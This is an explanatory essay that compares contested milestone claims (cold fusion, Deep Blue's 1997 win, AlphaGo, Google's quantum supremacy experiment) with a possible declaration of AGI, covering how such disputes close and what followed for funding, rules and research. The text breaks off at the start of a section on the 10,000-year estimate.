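# What past disputes over technology milestones predict about a declaration of AGI

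## What a contested milestone claim is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at roughly the human level or above. Several companies are trying to build one. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke of an "AGI era", but the company made no formal declaration. Earlier disputes over technology claims give us some basis for predicting what would follow if a company did declare AGI. In 1989 two chemists announced fusion at room temperature. In 1997 IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, and in 2019 Google said its quantum processor had done a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary supercomputers. All three announcements started arguments, which ended very differently.

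### The parts of a claim

A milestone claim is a public statement that a technology has crossed a named threshold. It becomes a declaration when an organisation makes it in its own name, not when an employee or executive gives an opinion. The difference can matter because a contract or law may attach consequences to an official statement but not to a personal opinion.

Suppose a farm-machinery company announces that its robot now picks strawberries as well as people do. The company is the claimant, and the achievement is whatever the robot did on the day. Because "as well as people" is vague, the company needs an operational test, a measurable procedure that stands in for the goal, such as weighing the undamaged fruit picked in eight hours. It also needs a baseline, the rival performance to compare with the robot's, which here is the total picked by a human crew working the neighbouring rows.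 If a growers' association with no stake in the company weighs the fruit and announces the result, and growers generally accept its word, the association is the adjudicator. Many claims have no adjudicator, so the claimant's announcement is the only judgment until somebody objects.

Objections come in five kinds, and they call for different evidence.

The result may be wrong. If a former employee shows that the scales counted some crates twice and the robot picked 60 kilograms, not 100, a recount settles the dispute.

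The baseline may be weak. For example, the human crew may have been students on their first day, when experienced pickers would have picked twice as much as the robot. The remedy is to repeat the contest against better rivals. Rivals can also improve after the announcement, so a comparison that was fair at the time may mean little a year later.

A third objection is that the test does not measure the goal, even if every number is correct. The robot worked in a greenhouse, where the berries hung at waist height from raised trays. Growers want a machine for open fields, where leaves hide the fruit. More weighing will not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what "picking strawberries" was supposed to mean.

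Critics may also say that the company chose the system boundary to make its result look better. Two technicians sat in a trailer and steered the arm by remote control whenever it got stuck, and the company didn't count their hours or wages. Whether "the robot" matched the crew depends on whether the technicians count as part of the robot.

Lastly, the credit may belong to others. A university group published the gripper's design three years earlier, and the company never mentioned it. The robot may still pick perfectly well, but the dispute is over who deserves credit for it, which affects patents, prizes and future grants.

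In practice, critics usually combine several of these objections, and a claimant can answer only the easiest. For example, a company that proves its scales were accurate has not answered the objection about the trailer.

### Why checking is not always enough

In new fields, a recount often can't settle disputes of the first kind. The British sociologist Harry Collins studied the physicists who tried to repeat Joseph Weber's reported detection of gravitational waves. They needed a working detector to find out whether there were waves, but they couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to find. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It is worst when there is no agreed result to calibrate the instrument against. Tests of machine intelligence are open to a similar problem. A low score may mean that the system lacks general ability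 or that the test is a poor one, and people can choose the reading that suits what they already thought of the system.

Such disputes do end, though, when the relevant community stops contesting the claim, for whatever reason. Sociologists call this closure. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, made the idea central to the study of technology. In their account, closure depends on whether the groups concerned see the problem as solved. They note that one of the experiments that helped discredit Weber's claim was not sensitive enough to test it.

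Pinch and Bijker's fuller scientific example concerns the shape of the Sun. From 1967 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke claimed to have observed that the Sun is slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole, which would have supported rivals of Einstein's theory of gravity. By 1974 eighteen major theoretical papers had challenged his claim. Then Henry Hill made a new measurement that contradicted Dicke's. The scientific press covered it widely, and from then on physicists cited Hill whenever the question came up. Nobody explored the possible loopholes in his experiment. Pinch and Bijker call this rhetorical closure, in which an argument or result ends the debate for the wider community without fully persuading the specialists. Advertising can have the same effect in technology. One Victorian bicycle maker tried to end worries about the dangers of high bicycles by advertising a model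 with "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the rider still sat high and too far forward.

The other mechanism in Pinch and Bijker is closure by redefinition of the problem, and their example is the air-filled tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres outpaced everything on the track. Cyclists and the public accepted the tyre, but as a way to go faster rather than as a cure for vibration. Pinch and Bijker add that a sceptic could still have objected that a race track does not test a bicycle's "real" speed on ordinary roads, which is the same complaint the strawberry growers made about the greenhouse.

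They found no close parallel to the tyre in their solar physics material, and suggest this may be because a small core of experts tends to decide a scientific controversy. A technology has many audiences, and it may be easier to change the question than to convince all of them of the same answer. They more or less acknowledge that this is speculation from a handful of cases. If they are right, it matters for AGI, whose audiences include investors, regulators, customers and several academic disciplines. A later paper, *The Social Construction of Technology*, describes closure as a final decision "or at least a cessation of further decision", so it can also happen without anyone deciding anything.

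### A threshold with several definitions

The term AGI originally described a kind of AI rather than a milestone. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper had little influence on usage. The term spread by another route, according to *Who coined the term “AGI”?* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence".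 Goertzel was lukewarm about it, and concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

Neither coinage came with an operational test. Others have since proposed several, which measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares some of the best known. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A proposal by 33 authors uses a theory from human psychometrics to test whether a system matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, including basic functions such as long-term memory. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs tasks.

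Aguilera Briones then uses the competing definitions to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the performance-based definition but not under three others, including the psychometric one and Chollet's. Under an economic definition, it could not be decided without evidence that the systems were replacing labour, and one position does not allow yes-or-no answers. A single author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The disagreement between definitions is the more durable finding, because a system can improve a great deal on one of these measures without improving equally on the rest.

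Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so. Definitions are probably only part of the explanation, because Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

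The philosopher Gallie (1956) described words like this in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He imagined a bowling championship with no points and "no official judges or strict rules of adjudication". One team excels at speed, another at direction, another at swerve, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they sincerely think it plays the game best. Gallie argued that "art" and "democracy" work the same way. Such a word praises an achievement with several parts, which reasonable people can rank differently, and what counts as achieving it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Each party also knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

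Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams might just be playing different games, in which case separate names would end the quarrel. He replied that they compete for one title as long as they all acknowledge a common exemplar, an admired earlier team whose play they are trying to live up to. It is doubtful that AGI has one. The human mind seems the natural candidate, but Goertzel told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Aguilera Briones leaves the question open and concludes from Gallie only that nobody should assume better capabilities will end the disagreement, which seems a safe conclusion. If there is no exemplar, splitting AGI into several terms would resolve some of the dispute, but RAND's evidence suggests that much of it would remain.

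People tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think*. Critics who do this are redefining the milestone by changing what counts as reaching it. Claimants can redefine it too. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line after each advance, including chess and Go, to keep machines on the far side, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. The two disagree about the test for AGI, and could do so even if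 they accepted the same benchmark scores.

The field also has no adjudicator whose ruling all sides would accept. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the systems, and that a company's definition is easily shaped by what its own model does best. A company's claim to have met its own definition isn't necessarily false, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to judge it.

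### What a claim sets in motion

A claim can have effects long before closure, even if it turns out to be wrong. Sociologists of expectations study these effects, treating predictions as actions with consequences in the present. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) discuss this research in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when its value is still unproven and its backers have to keep investing anyway. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, adds that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual outcome.

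Aguilera Briones contends that whoever sets the working definition of AGI decides when people can say "we have arrived", and that this moment changes company valuations, triggers or delays regulation, and reorders research priorities. These effects are plausible, but the paper argues for them without measuring them. Older disputes offer a way to check for such effects because their consequences have had time to show.

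The same questions apply to each case: who made the declaration and by what test, who rebutted it and on which of the five grounds, how the dispute ended, and what followed for money, rules and attention. Money means public funding and private investment. Rules include laws, official guidelines and the terms of contracts, some of which contain a trigger, a provision that takes effect when a stated condition is met. Attention is what researchers chose to work on next. For AGI, the main concern is safety effort, the money, staff, computing power and research that go into preventing harm from AI systems.

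It can be hard to tell whether a milestone claim caused what followed it. Suppose the government opens a fund for farm robots two months after the strawberry demonstration. The demonstration may have prompted the fund. But the legislature may have approved the money a year earlier, a shortage of pickers may have led to both the fund and the robot, or the company may have heard that the fund was coming and timed its announcement to match. The dates would be the same in each case. Better evidence would be a budget document, committee record or researcher's account that gives the claim as a reason, or a comparison with what a similar field received when nobody had announced anything.

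## Chess in 1997 and Go in 2016

Chess has exact rules and an obvious winner, so nobody could dispute the score when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. People argued instead about whether the match had been fair and what winning at chess has to do with intelligence. The argument about fairness faded within a few years, but the one about intelligence was much older than Deep Blue, and some critics had their reply ready before it won.

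### What people expected chess to prove

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, discusses the mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play the game in 1950. Most people thought chess required thinking, so Shannon argued that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The second option is the AI effect, which Shannon predicted before any computer could play a full game.

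In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they required the machine to make good moves for the right reasons, and considered the work valuable only as an attempt to simulate human thought. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

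In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that chess programs would never be able to beat everyone. In a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that some programs might do so, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Offered a game, one might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter took the idea from the psychologist Eliot Hearst, who argued that a program could not match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and grasp abstract concepts.

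Simon and Hofstadter both used chess as an operational test for something much vaguer. That works only if winning at chess requires the vaguer thing, and neither had strong evidence that it does. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set a plainer condition when he created a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, whatever its method.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

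No chess program can examine every possible game. A game between masters lasts about 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player), with around 38 legal moves at each, so the number of possible sequences has more than 130 digits. A program has to look a limited number of moves ahead, score each position it reaches, and work backwards from those scores to choose a move.

Suppose a chess program playing White is choosing between two moves, A and B, and a higher score is better for White. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions that score +1 and 0. Black will pick the 0, so A is worth 0. The program then looks at B and finds a reply that leads to −2. It can skip Black's other reply, because B is now worth at most −2, which is worse than A. The minimax algorithm scores moves this way, by assuming that one side always picks the highest score and the other the lowest. Skipping replies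 that can't change the program's choice is called alpha-beta pruning.

Shannon described minimax in 1950 but expected it to play slowly and badly. He preferred a program that would consider only the promising moves, as people do. But minimax was easy to write and played better on faster computers. By the early 1970s, programmers had almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

Deep Blue took this approach about as far as 1990s hardware allowed. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. The usual figure for its speed, 200 million positions a second, applies to quiet positions. It searched about 100 million a second in positions full of captures and threats, and averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the 1997 match. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 plies, and it followed the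 most forcing sequences much further, in some positions to around 40.

Deep Blue relied on a great deal of human chess knowledge as well as speed, and the usual description of it as "brute force" leaves that knowledge out. To score a position, its chips checked for about 8,000 features, each with its own weight. For example, they scanned the board column by column to see whether an enemy pawn blocked a rook. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the scoring. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, worked on the scoring full time from August of that year.

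However, that knowledge was useful only for chess, and Deep Blue could not have discussed poetry. Hofstadter had been wrong about what a champion program would have to be like. Simon had been wrong about the date, by about thirty years, and about the method. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story reprinted in February 1996, reported that he admitted he had not expected computers to match people through brute force rather than selectivity.

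### Six games in New York

Kasparov had won the 1996 match 4–2 after losing the first game, and most experts expected him to do at least as well in the rematch. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who were there, describe it game by game in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. IBM put up $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. The players met on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building while a paying audience watched on screens downstairs.

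Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue gradually restricted his pieces in a style that few experts would have taken for a computer's, and he resigned. At one point Deep Blue could have won material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that kept its advantage and gave him no counterplay. He thought only the world's top players could have found that move. At the end, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let him force a draw by perpetual check. He did not see it, and his own team told him over lunch the next day. Kasparov could not understand how the same machine had found the bishop move and missed the draw. After the third game, he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for it.

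If he was right, the winner was a team of people and a computer, and the system boundary was wrong, as it was for the strawberry robot with two technicians in a trailer.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought any chess programmer could explain the anomaly. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes over a move, but it spent roughly 15 on the bishop move. It was going to move the queen until a deeper search lowered the value of that line, so it kept searching. Everything it needed to find the bishop move was within its search depth, but the drawing sequence was a few plies too long, a limitation programmers call the horizon effect. Schaeffer and Plaat added that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so perhaps it wasn't so easy to find.

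This explanation is convincing, and it could have been checked against the machine's records. After the fifth game, Kasparov demanded that a log of its calculations be sealed, and IBM agreed to leave a copy with a neutral party. *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997) reported that the next evening, after winning the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. The team's leader, C. J. Tan, said that nobody had helped the computer during the games and that parts of the logs might eventually appear in scientific journals. When a reporter asked Kasparov whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he said only that there had been things in the match "well beyond my understanding".

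Rerunning the program from the same position would have been a poor substitute for the logs. Campbell and colleagues say that the search was non-deterministic, because small differences in timing changed how the processors shared the work. A different move on the second run would therefore not have proved that a person had intervened. IBM later put the logs on its website, and nobody has used them to show human intervention, but Kasparov had wanted them while the match was still news.

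By then Kasparov had lost the match 3.5 to 2.5. He drew the third, fourth and fifth games after having the better position in each. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour.

Schaeffer and Plaat warmly congratulated the Deep Blue team, but to the question of whether the computer was now better than the best human players, they answered "No, at least not yet". Their objections concerned the baseline, meaning the human play the computer was compared with. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to turn his chances into wins. They also noted that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, while a human challenger would have had to beat the other contenders first, and they thought a player with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given the machine trouble.

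Kasparov asked for a winner-take-all rematch of ten games over 20 days. He also wanted logs of earlier Deep Blue games in advance and an organiser other than IBM. The last condition was reasonable, because IBM had been both his opponent and his host and was paying all the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

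IBM refused Kasparov a rematch that autumn. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," a spokesperson told the press. The chess columnist Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, had bet several magnums of champagne that IBM would refuse. He warned that six games were too small a sample and that many in the chess world would see the refusal as cynical. Accounts differ on what became of the machine, which outsiders never got to test. Keene reported that IBM had put it to work on financial and medical data, Ensmenger writes that the company took it apart at once, and according to IBM's corporate history, *Deep Blue*, it was retired to the Smithsonian.

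The Deep Blue team won the Fredkin Prize that summer (Peterson, 1997), so its claim to have beaten a world champion had something like an official ruling behind it. Other machines settled the broader question of whether computers or people played better chess. Kasparov has since written that people stopped being able to compete with computers soon after his defeat, and that a phone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he admits he was a sore loser and apologises for it, according to The Wall Street Journal (2017).

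The dispute ended because later chess programs were so strong that the answer became obvious, and the 1997 evidence stopped mattering. This doesn't fit either of the mechanisms of closure that Pinch and Bijker described, since nobody persuaded the doubters that six games had been enough or changed the question. Later progress may also settle a dispute in favor of a company that makes a premature claim in a fast-moving field, but only if the disagreement is about how good the machine is at an agreed task.

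### What the victory meant

Hofstadter's best-known comment on Deep Blue begins, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realised it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but chess could be played without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to the 1997 defeat, but it appeared in the New York Times story of February 1996, when Kasparov had just won the first match. Hofstadter had changed his mind after a decade of progress in computer chess and one game lost by Kasparov.

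In 1979 he had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music or literature. Now he no longer did, arguing that the arts draw on emotion and mortality and need a soul. If a computer ever produced music or literature at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing."

Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a chess program good enough to beat everyone would have general intelligence. Once a program without general intelligence was close to doing so, the prediction had failed. It was then sensible to stop using chess as a test, although this was certainly a redefinition and is easy to call moving the goalposts. But his next test, art, had no better evidence behind it than chess had in 1979.

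Other people's conclusions about Deep Blue followed from their definitions of thinking. Simon held that a system thinks to some degree if it knows where to look for an answer. Deep Blue discarded useless moves, so he said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He considered a machine that won at it no more important than a pocket calculator. He believed human intelligence required consciousness, so no match result could have changed his view. The forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax return without triggering an audit.

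The computer scientist McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were "rushing to assure us" after the match that the machine was not intelligent. He also admitted to mistakes of his own, having told his students a year earlier that computers were many years from challenging the best players. Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, for example, gave Deep Blue no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Shortly after the match, Kasparov credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and thought it might deserve a Nobel Prize, but years later, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that it was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock.

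John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in *AI as Sport* (1997) that the effort to win tournaments had taught researchers very little. He did not care much whether Deep Blue was "really" thinking. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

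McCarthy described three human methods that chess programmers had given up. People consider only a few promising moves. They recognise that a move is bad for the same reason that a similar move was bad elsewhere, whereas a program might reject the same move millions of times. They also divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. He thought people would play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 almost as well as the ordinary game, but that existing programs could not search it to any depth. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing power, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers, so that a program could win only by using better ideas.

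In a draft, McCarthy (1989) was already complaining that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science, so nobody can accuse him of changing the test because a machine had passed it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also said in 1958 that the machine should make its moves for the right reasons. Some of what looks like the AI effect in 1997 was people holding chess programs to the standard that early advocates of computer chess had set.

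Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy and tries to explain how it happened. Chess had a large literature, a ready-made notation and numerical ratings, so a researcher could show measurable progress every year. Showing progress mattered a lot in the 1970s, after a critical British review, the Lighthill Report, led to cuts in AI funding. Minimax gave the quickest improvement, so almost everyone used it. In Ensmenger's words, "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared."

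The narrowing of research that Ensmenger describes was well under way by the early 1970s, so the 1997 announcement can't have caused it. Researchers had arranged their work around the target decades before anyone reached it. If the same thing happens with AGI, the choice of test may steer research more than any declaration that a system has passed.

### What IBM did with the win

The match was very good advertising for IBM. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million, while Keene quoted an estimate of $200 million. Both figures are rough, since nobody has a reliable way to measure this. IBM's shares rose by more than $10 to a record high, and Kasparov later argued that the win had added $11.4 billion to the company's value in just over a week. IBM had spent an estimated $20 million developing and promoting Deep Blue.

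McCarthy suspected that a big company would find chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. Public funders had been wary of chess research for years. In the 1970s he explained to a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's chess program was relevant to the general problem of recognising complex patterns. The manager accepted the argument but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" in the dissertation.

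In December 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would first be used to study protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its three-dimensional shape. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) described the planned machine as 1,000 times more powerful than the one that had beaten Kasparov, and an IBM vice-president made the same comparison in CBS News' *IBM Plans New Supercomputer... Blue Gene*. IBM aimed for a quadrillion operations a second within four to five years.

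Blue Gene/L became the world's fastest computer in September 2004. IBM gives its speed as 280 trillion operations a second, a little over a quarter of the original target. Scientists used the Blue Gene family to model the climate, radioactive decay and car batteries as well as biological molecules. The breakthrough in predicting protein structures came from DeepMind's AlphaFold.

It's hard to say how much of this IBM owed to the chess match. IBM says it built on its experience with Deep Blue when it founded an institute in 1999 to apply large computers to business and scientific problems. It also used Deep Blue to explain Blue Gene to the public. But IBM was already in the business of selling supercomputers, and it developed Blue Gene with the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which needed fast machines for its own work. IBM would probably have built something similar if Kasparov had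 won, though it might have had more trouble getting news coverage for it.

### AlphaGo and the government plans

Go was the obvious next game. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361, so a Go program can't simply search them all. McCarthy believed that a strong Go program would have to divide the board into regions as people do, and that nobody yet knew how to make a computer do this well. In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best programs still played like advanced amateurs. Some researchers hoped that the field would have to find more general methods for Go than it had for chess.

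AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. One network learned which moves were worth considering, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who was winning. A search then explored the promising lines. In effect, the first network let AlphaGo ignore most of the legal moves, an approach McCarthy had wanted and chess programmers had dropped. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2017), in *Dennis Hassabis reviews Deep Thinking*, contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, which followed instructions that engineers and chess professionals had carefully honed. Hassabis is hardly neutral, but the difference he describes is real.

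In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. Hassabis described Lee as "widely hailed as the greatest player of the past decade", and few people disputed the result, partly because the margin was clear. DeepMind had also published a description of its method in *Nature* before the match, and it did not retire the program afterwards. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none. DeepMind thus gave sceptics much of what IBM had refused Kasparov.

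Governments seemed to respond quickly. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, South Korea announced that it would invest about one trillion won (some $860 million) in AI over five years. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Many commentators have since called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for Asia, after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into spending more on science and technology. The investor Kai-Fu Lee did much to popularise the comparison for China.

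The match may well have determined when South Korea announced its programme and how much attention the announcement got, but it is much less likely to have created the programme. The announcement came two days after the match, which is too little time to design a five-year programme. The government had also been funding Exobrain, a ten-year project on machines that understand language, since 2013, and when it announced the trillion won, it was not clear how much of the money was new.

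China's State Council named AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match, in its "Internet Plus" policy for bringing the internet into other industries. Several ministries followed with a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, and work on it had probably begun before the match. AlphaGo could still have influenced the 2017 plan, which came 16 months after the match, by making it more ambitious or helping its supporters inside the government win an argument. Showing that would take drafts or budgets from before and after March 2016.

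Deep Blue beat a more famous champion than AlphaGo did, and on American soil, but no American AI programme of similar size followed. Deep Blue's method was of little use outside chess and similar games. By 2016, companies were already using neural networks to recognise speech and images, and officials in Seoul and Beijing already had AI policies that a famous victory could help them win support for.

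## Quantum computing: Google's supremacy claim and Microsoft's topological qubit

In October 2019, Google announced that its quantum processor had finished in 200 seconds a calculation that would take the fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. Anyone watching chess or Go can see who won, but nobody could check Google's answer directly, because checking it was as hard as the calculation itself. Physicists had to infer that the machine had worked. The 10,000 years was an estimate, and before Google's paper came out, IBM put the figure at two and a half days. In 2025, Microsoft announced a new kind of quantum hardware and started a more basic argument about whether the effect behind it exists.

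### From "supremacy" to "advantage"

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which give 0 or 1 when measured, like ordinary bits. Before measurement, a group of n qubits can be in a combination of all its possible strings of 0s and 1s, and describing that combination takes 2^n numbers. An ordinary, or "classical", computer runs out of memory for those numbers at around fifty qubits. Physicists therefore suspected that quantum machines could do things classical ones couldn't, an idea that Preskill (2012), in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, called "widely believed but unproven".

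In a 2011 lecture, John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, proposed the name "quantum supremacy" for the point at which controlled quantum systems could perform tasks, useful or not, that were beyond ordinary digital computers. *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* (2017) quotes a stricter definition, under which no known algorithm running on an existing supercomputer can do the task in a reasonable time. Because this definition covers only known algorithms and existing supercomputers, a claim can be true when a company makes it and false two years later, even though the quantum machine has not changed.

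In 2017 "quantum advantage" was one of several alternatives to "quantum supremacy" that had not caught on. It has since largely replaced "supremacy", partly because some physicists disliked the echo of "white supremacy". Its meaning has also changed. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the field, describes a shift in emphasis from beating classical machines to practical value. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, a company post from July 2026, adds the condition that someone can rigorously validate the result. Both changes in meaning are reasonable, but they allow a critic to accept everything Google reported in 2019 and still deny that it achieved quantum advantage.

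### Google's experiment

Google chose its test before it had the result. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016), written mostly by Google researchers, proposed the task and a way of scoring it three years earlier, and predicted that about fifty qubits would be enough to demonstrate supremacy.

The processor, Sycamore, had 53 working qubits in a grid. A program for it is a circuit, a list of operations called gates that each change one or two qubits. Each of Google's random circuits had 20 cycles. In each cycle, every qubit got a randomly chosen one-qubit gate, and then neighbouring pairs went through two-qubit gates in a fixed pattern. At the end Google measured all the qubits, which gave a string of 53 digits. Running one circuit a million times took 200 seconds.

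Some strings come out more often than others because quantum interference reinforces some outcomes and cancels others. Each circuit therefore has its own pattern of likely and unlikely strings, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies. The task has almost no practical use. In Google's announcement, *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Martinis and Boixo (2019) explained that simulating a random circuit usually takes an enormous amount of computing because the circuit has no structure for a classical program to exploit.

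Sycamore also made many errors. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) gives error rates of about 0.6% for each two-qubit gate and 4% for each measurement. The largest circuits had 430 two-qubit gates, so the chance that all of them worked was 0.994^430, or about 7.5%. The chance that all 53 measurements were right was about 11%. The chance of both was less than 1%, and errors in the one-qubit gates lowered it to roughly 0.2%, or about one run in 500. Google could not tell which runs were free of errors.

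### Scoring a machine that is usually wrong

To find such a faint signal, Google used the linear cross-entropy score:

F = 2^n × (mean ideal probability of the sampled strings) − 1

The ideal probability of a string is how often a flawless quantum computer would produce it. A classical computer has to calculate this from the circuit.

For example, a two-qubit circuit might be designed to produce 00 half the time and 11 the other half, and never 01 or 10. Random guesses among the four strings have a mean ideal probability of 1/4, so they score 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0. A flawless machine returns only strings with an ideal probability of 1/2, so it scores 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1. A machine that works properly once in 500 runs and otherwise produces random strings has a mean of (1/500 × 1/2) + (499/500 × 1/4) = 0.2505, so it scores 4 × 0.2505 − 1 = 0.002.

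With 53 qubits there are about nine quadrillion possible strings, but the results are the same. Uniform guessing still scores 0, because the ideal probabilities add up to 1 and so their average is 1/2^53. Google AI Quantum and collaborators (2019) set out the calculation for a perfect device in their *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"*. In a large random circuit with D = 2^n possible strings, the share of strings with an ideal probability close to p is proportional to D·e^(−Dp), so most strings are less likely than average and a few are several times more likely. A perfect device returns each string in proportion to p, so the mean ideal probability of the strings it returns is the integral of D²p²e^(−Dp), or 2/D. That is twice the mean for guessing, and it gives a score of D × 2/D − 1 = 1.

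Google's score for its hardest circuits was about 0.002, so its strings were on average 1.002 times as probable as random ones. The statistical error in a score this low is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of strings. A million strings would give an error of 0.001, which is too large to be convincing. Google collected 30 million across ten circuits, which reduced the error to about 0.0002.

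The formula requires the ideal probabilities, but Google claimed that no classical computer could calculate them for these circuits. Google therefore measured the score on easier circuits, with fewer qubits or with some gates removed, for which a classical computer could calculate the probabilities. It compared those scores with a prediction based on the error rates of the individual gates and measurements, found that they agreed, and extrapolated to the hard circuits. *What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020) identifies the same two supports for the claim: the comparison with supercomputers on a specific set of circuits and the model built from component errors.

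Hangleiter calls this "a proxy of a proxy" for what physicists wanted to know, but defends it as normal experimental practice, since several extrapolations gave the same answer. Other researchers later confirmed that Sycamore had performed as Google said. Once classical methods had improved enough, they calculated the score for the 2019 circuits directly, and it agreed with Google's estimate within the error bars.

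### The 10,000 years

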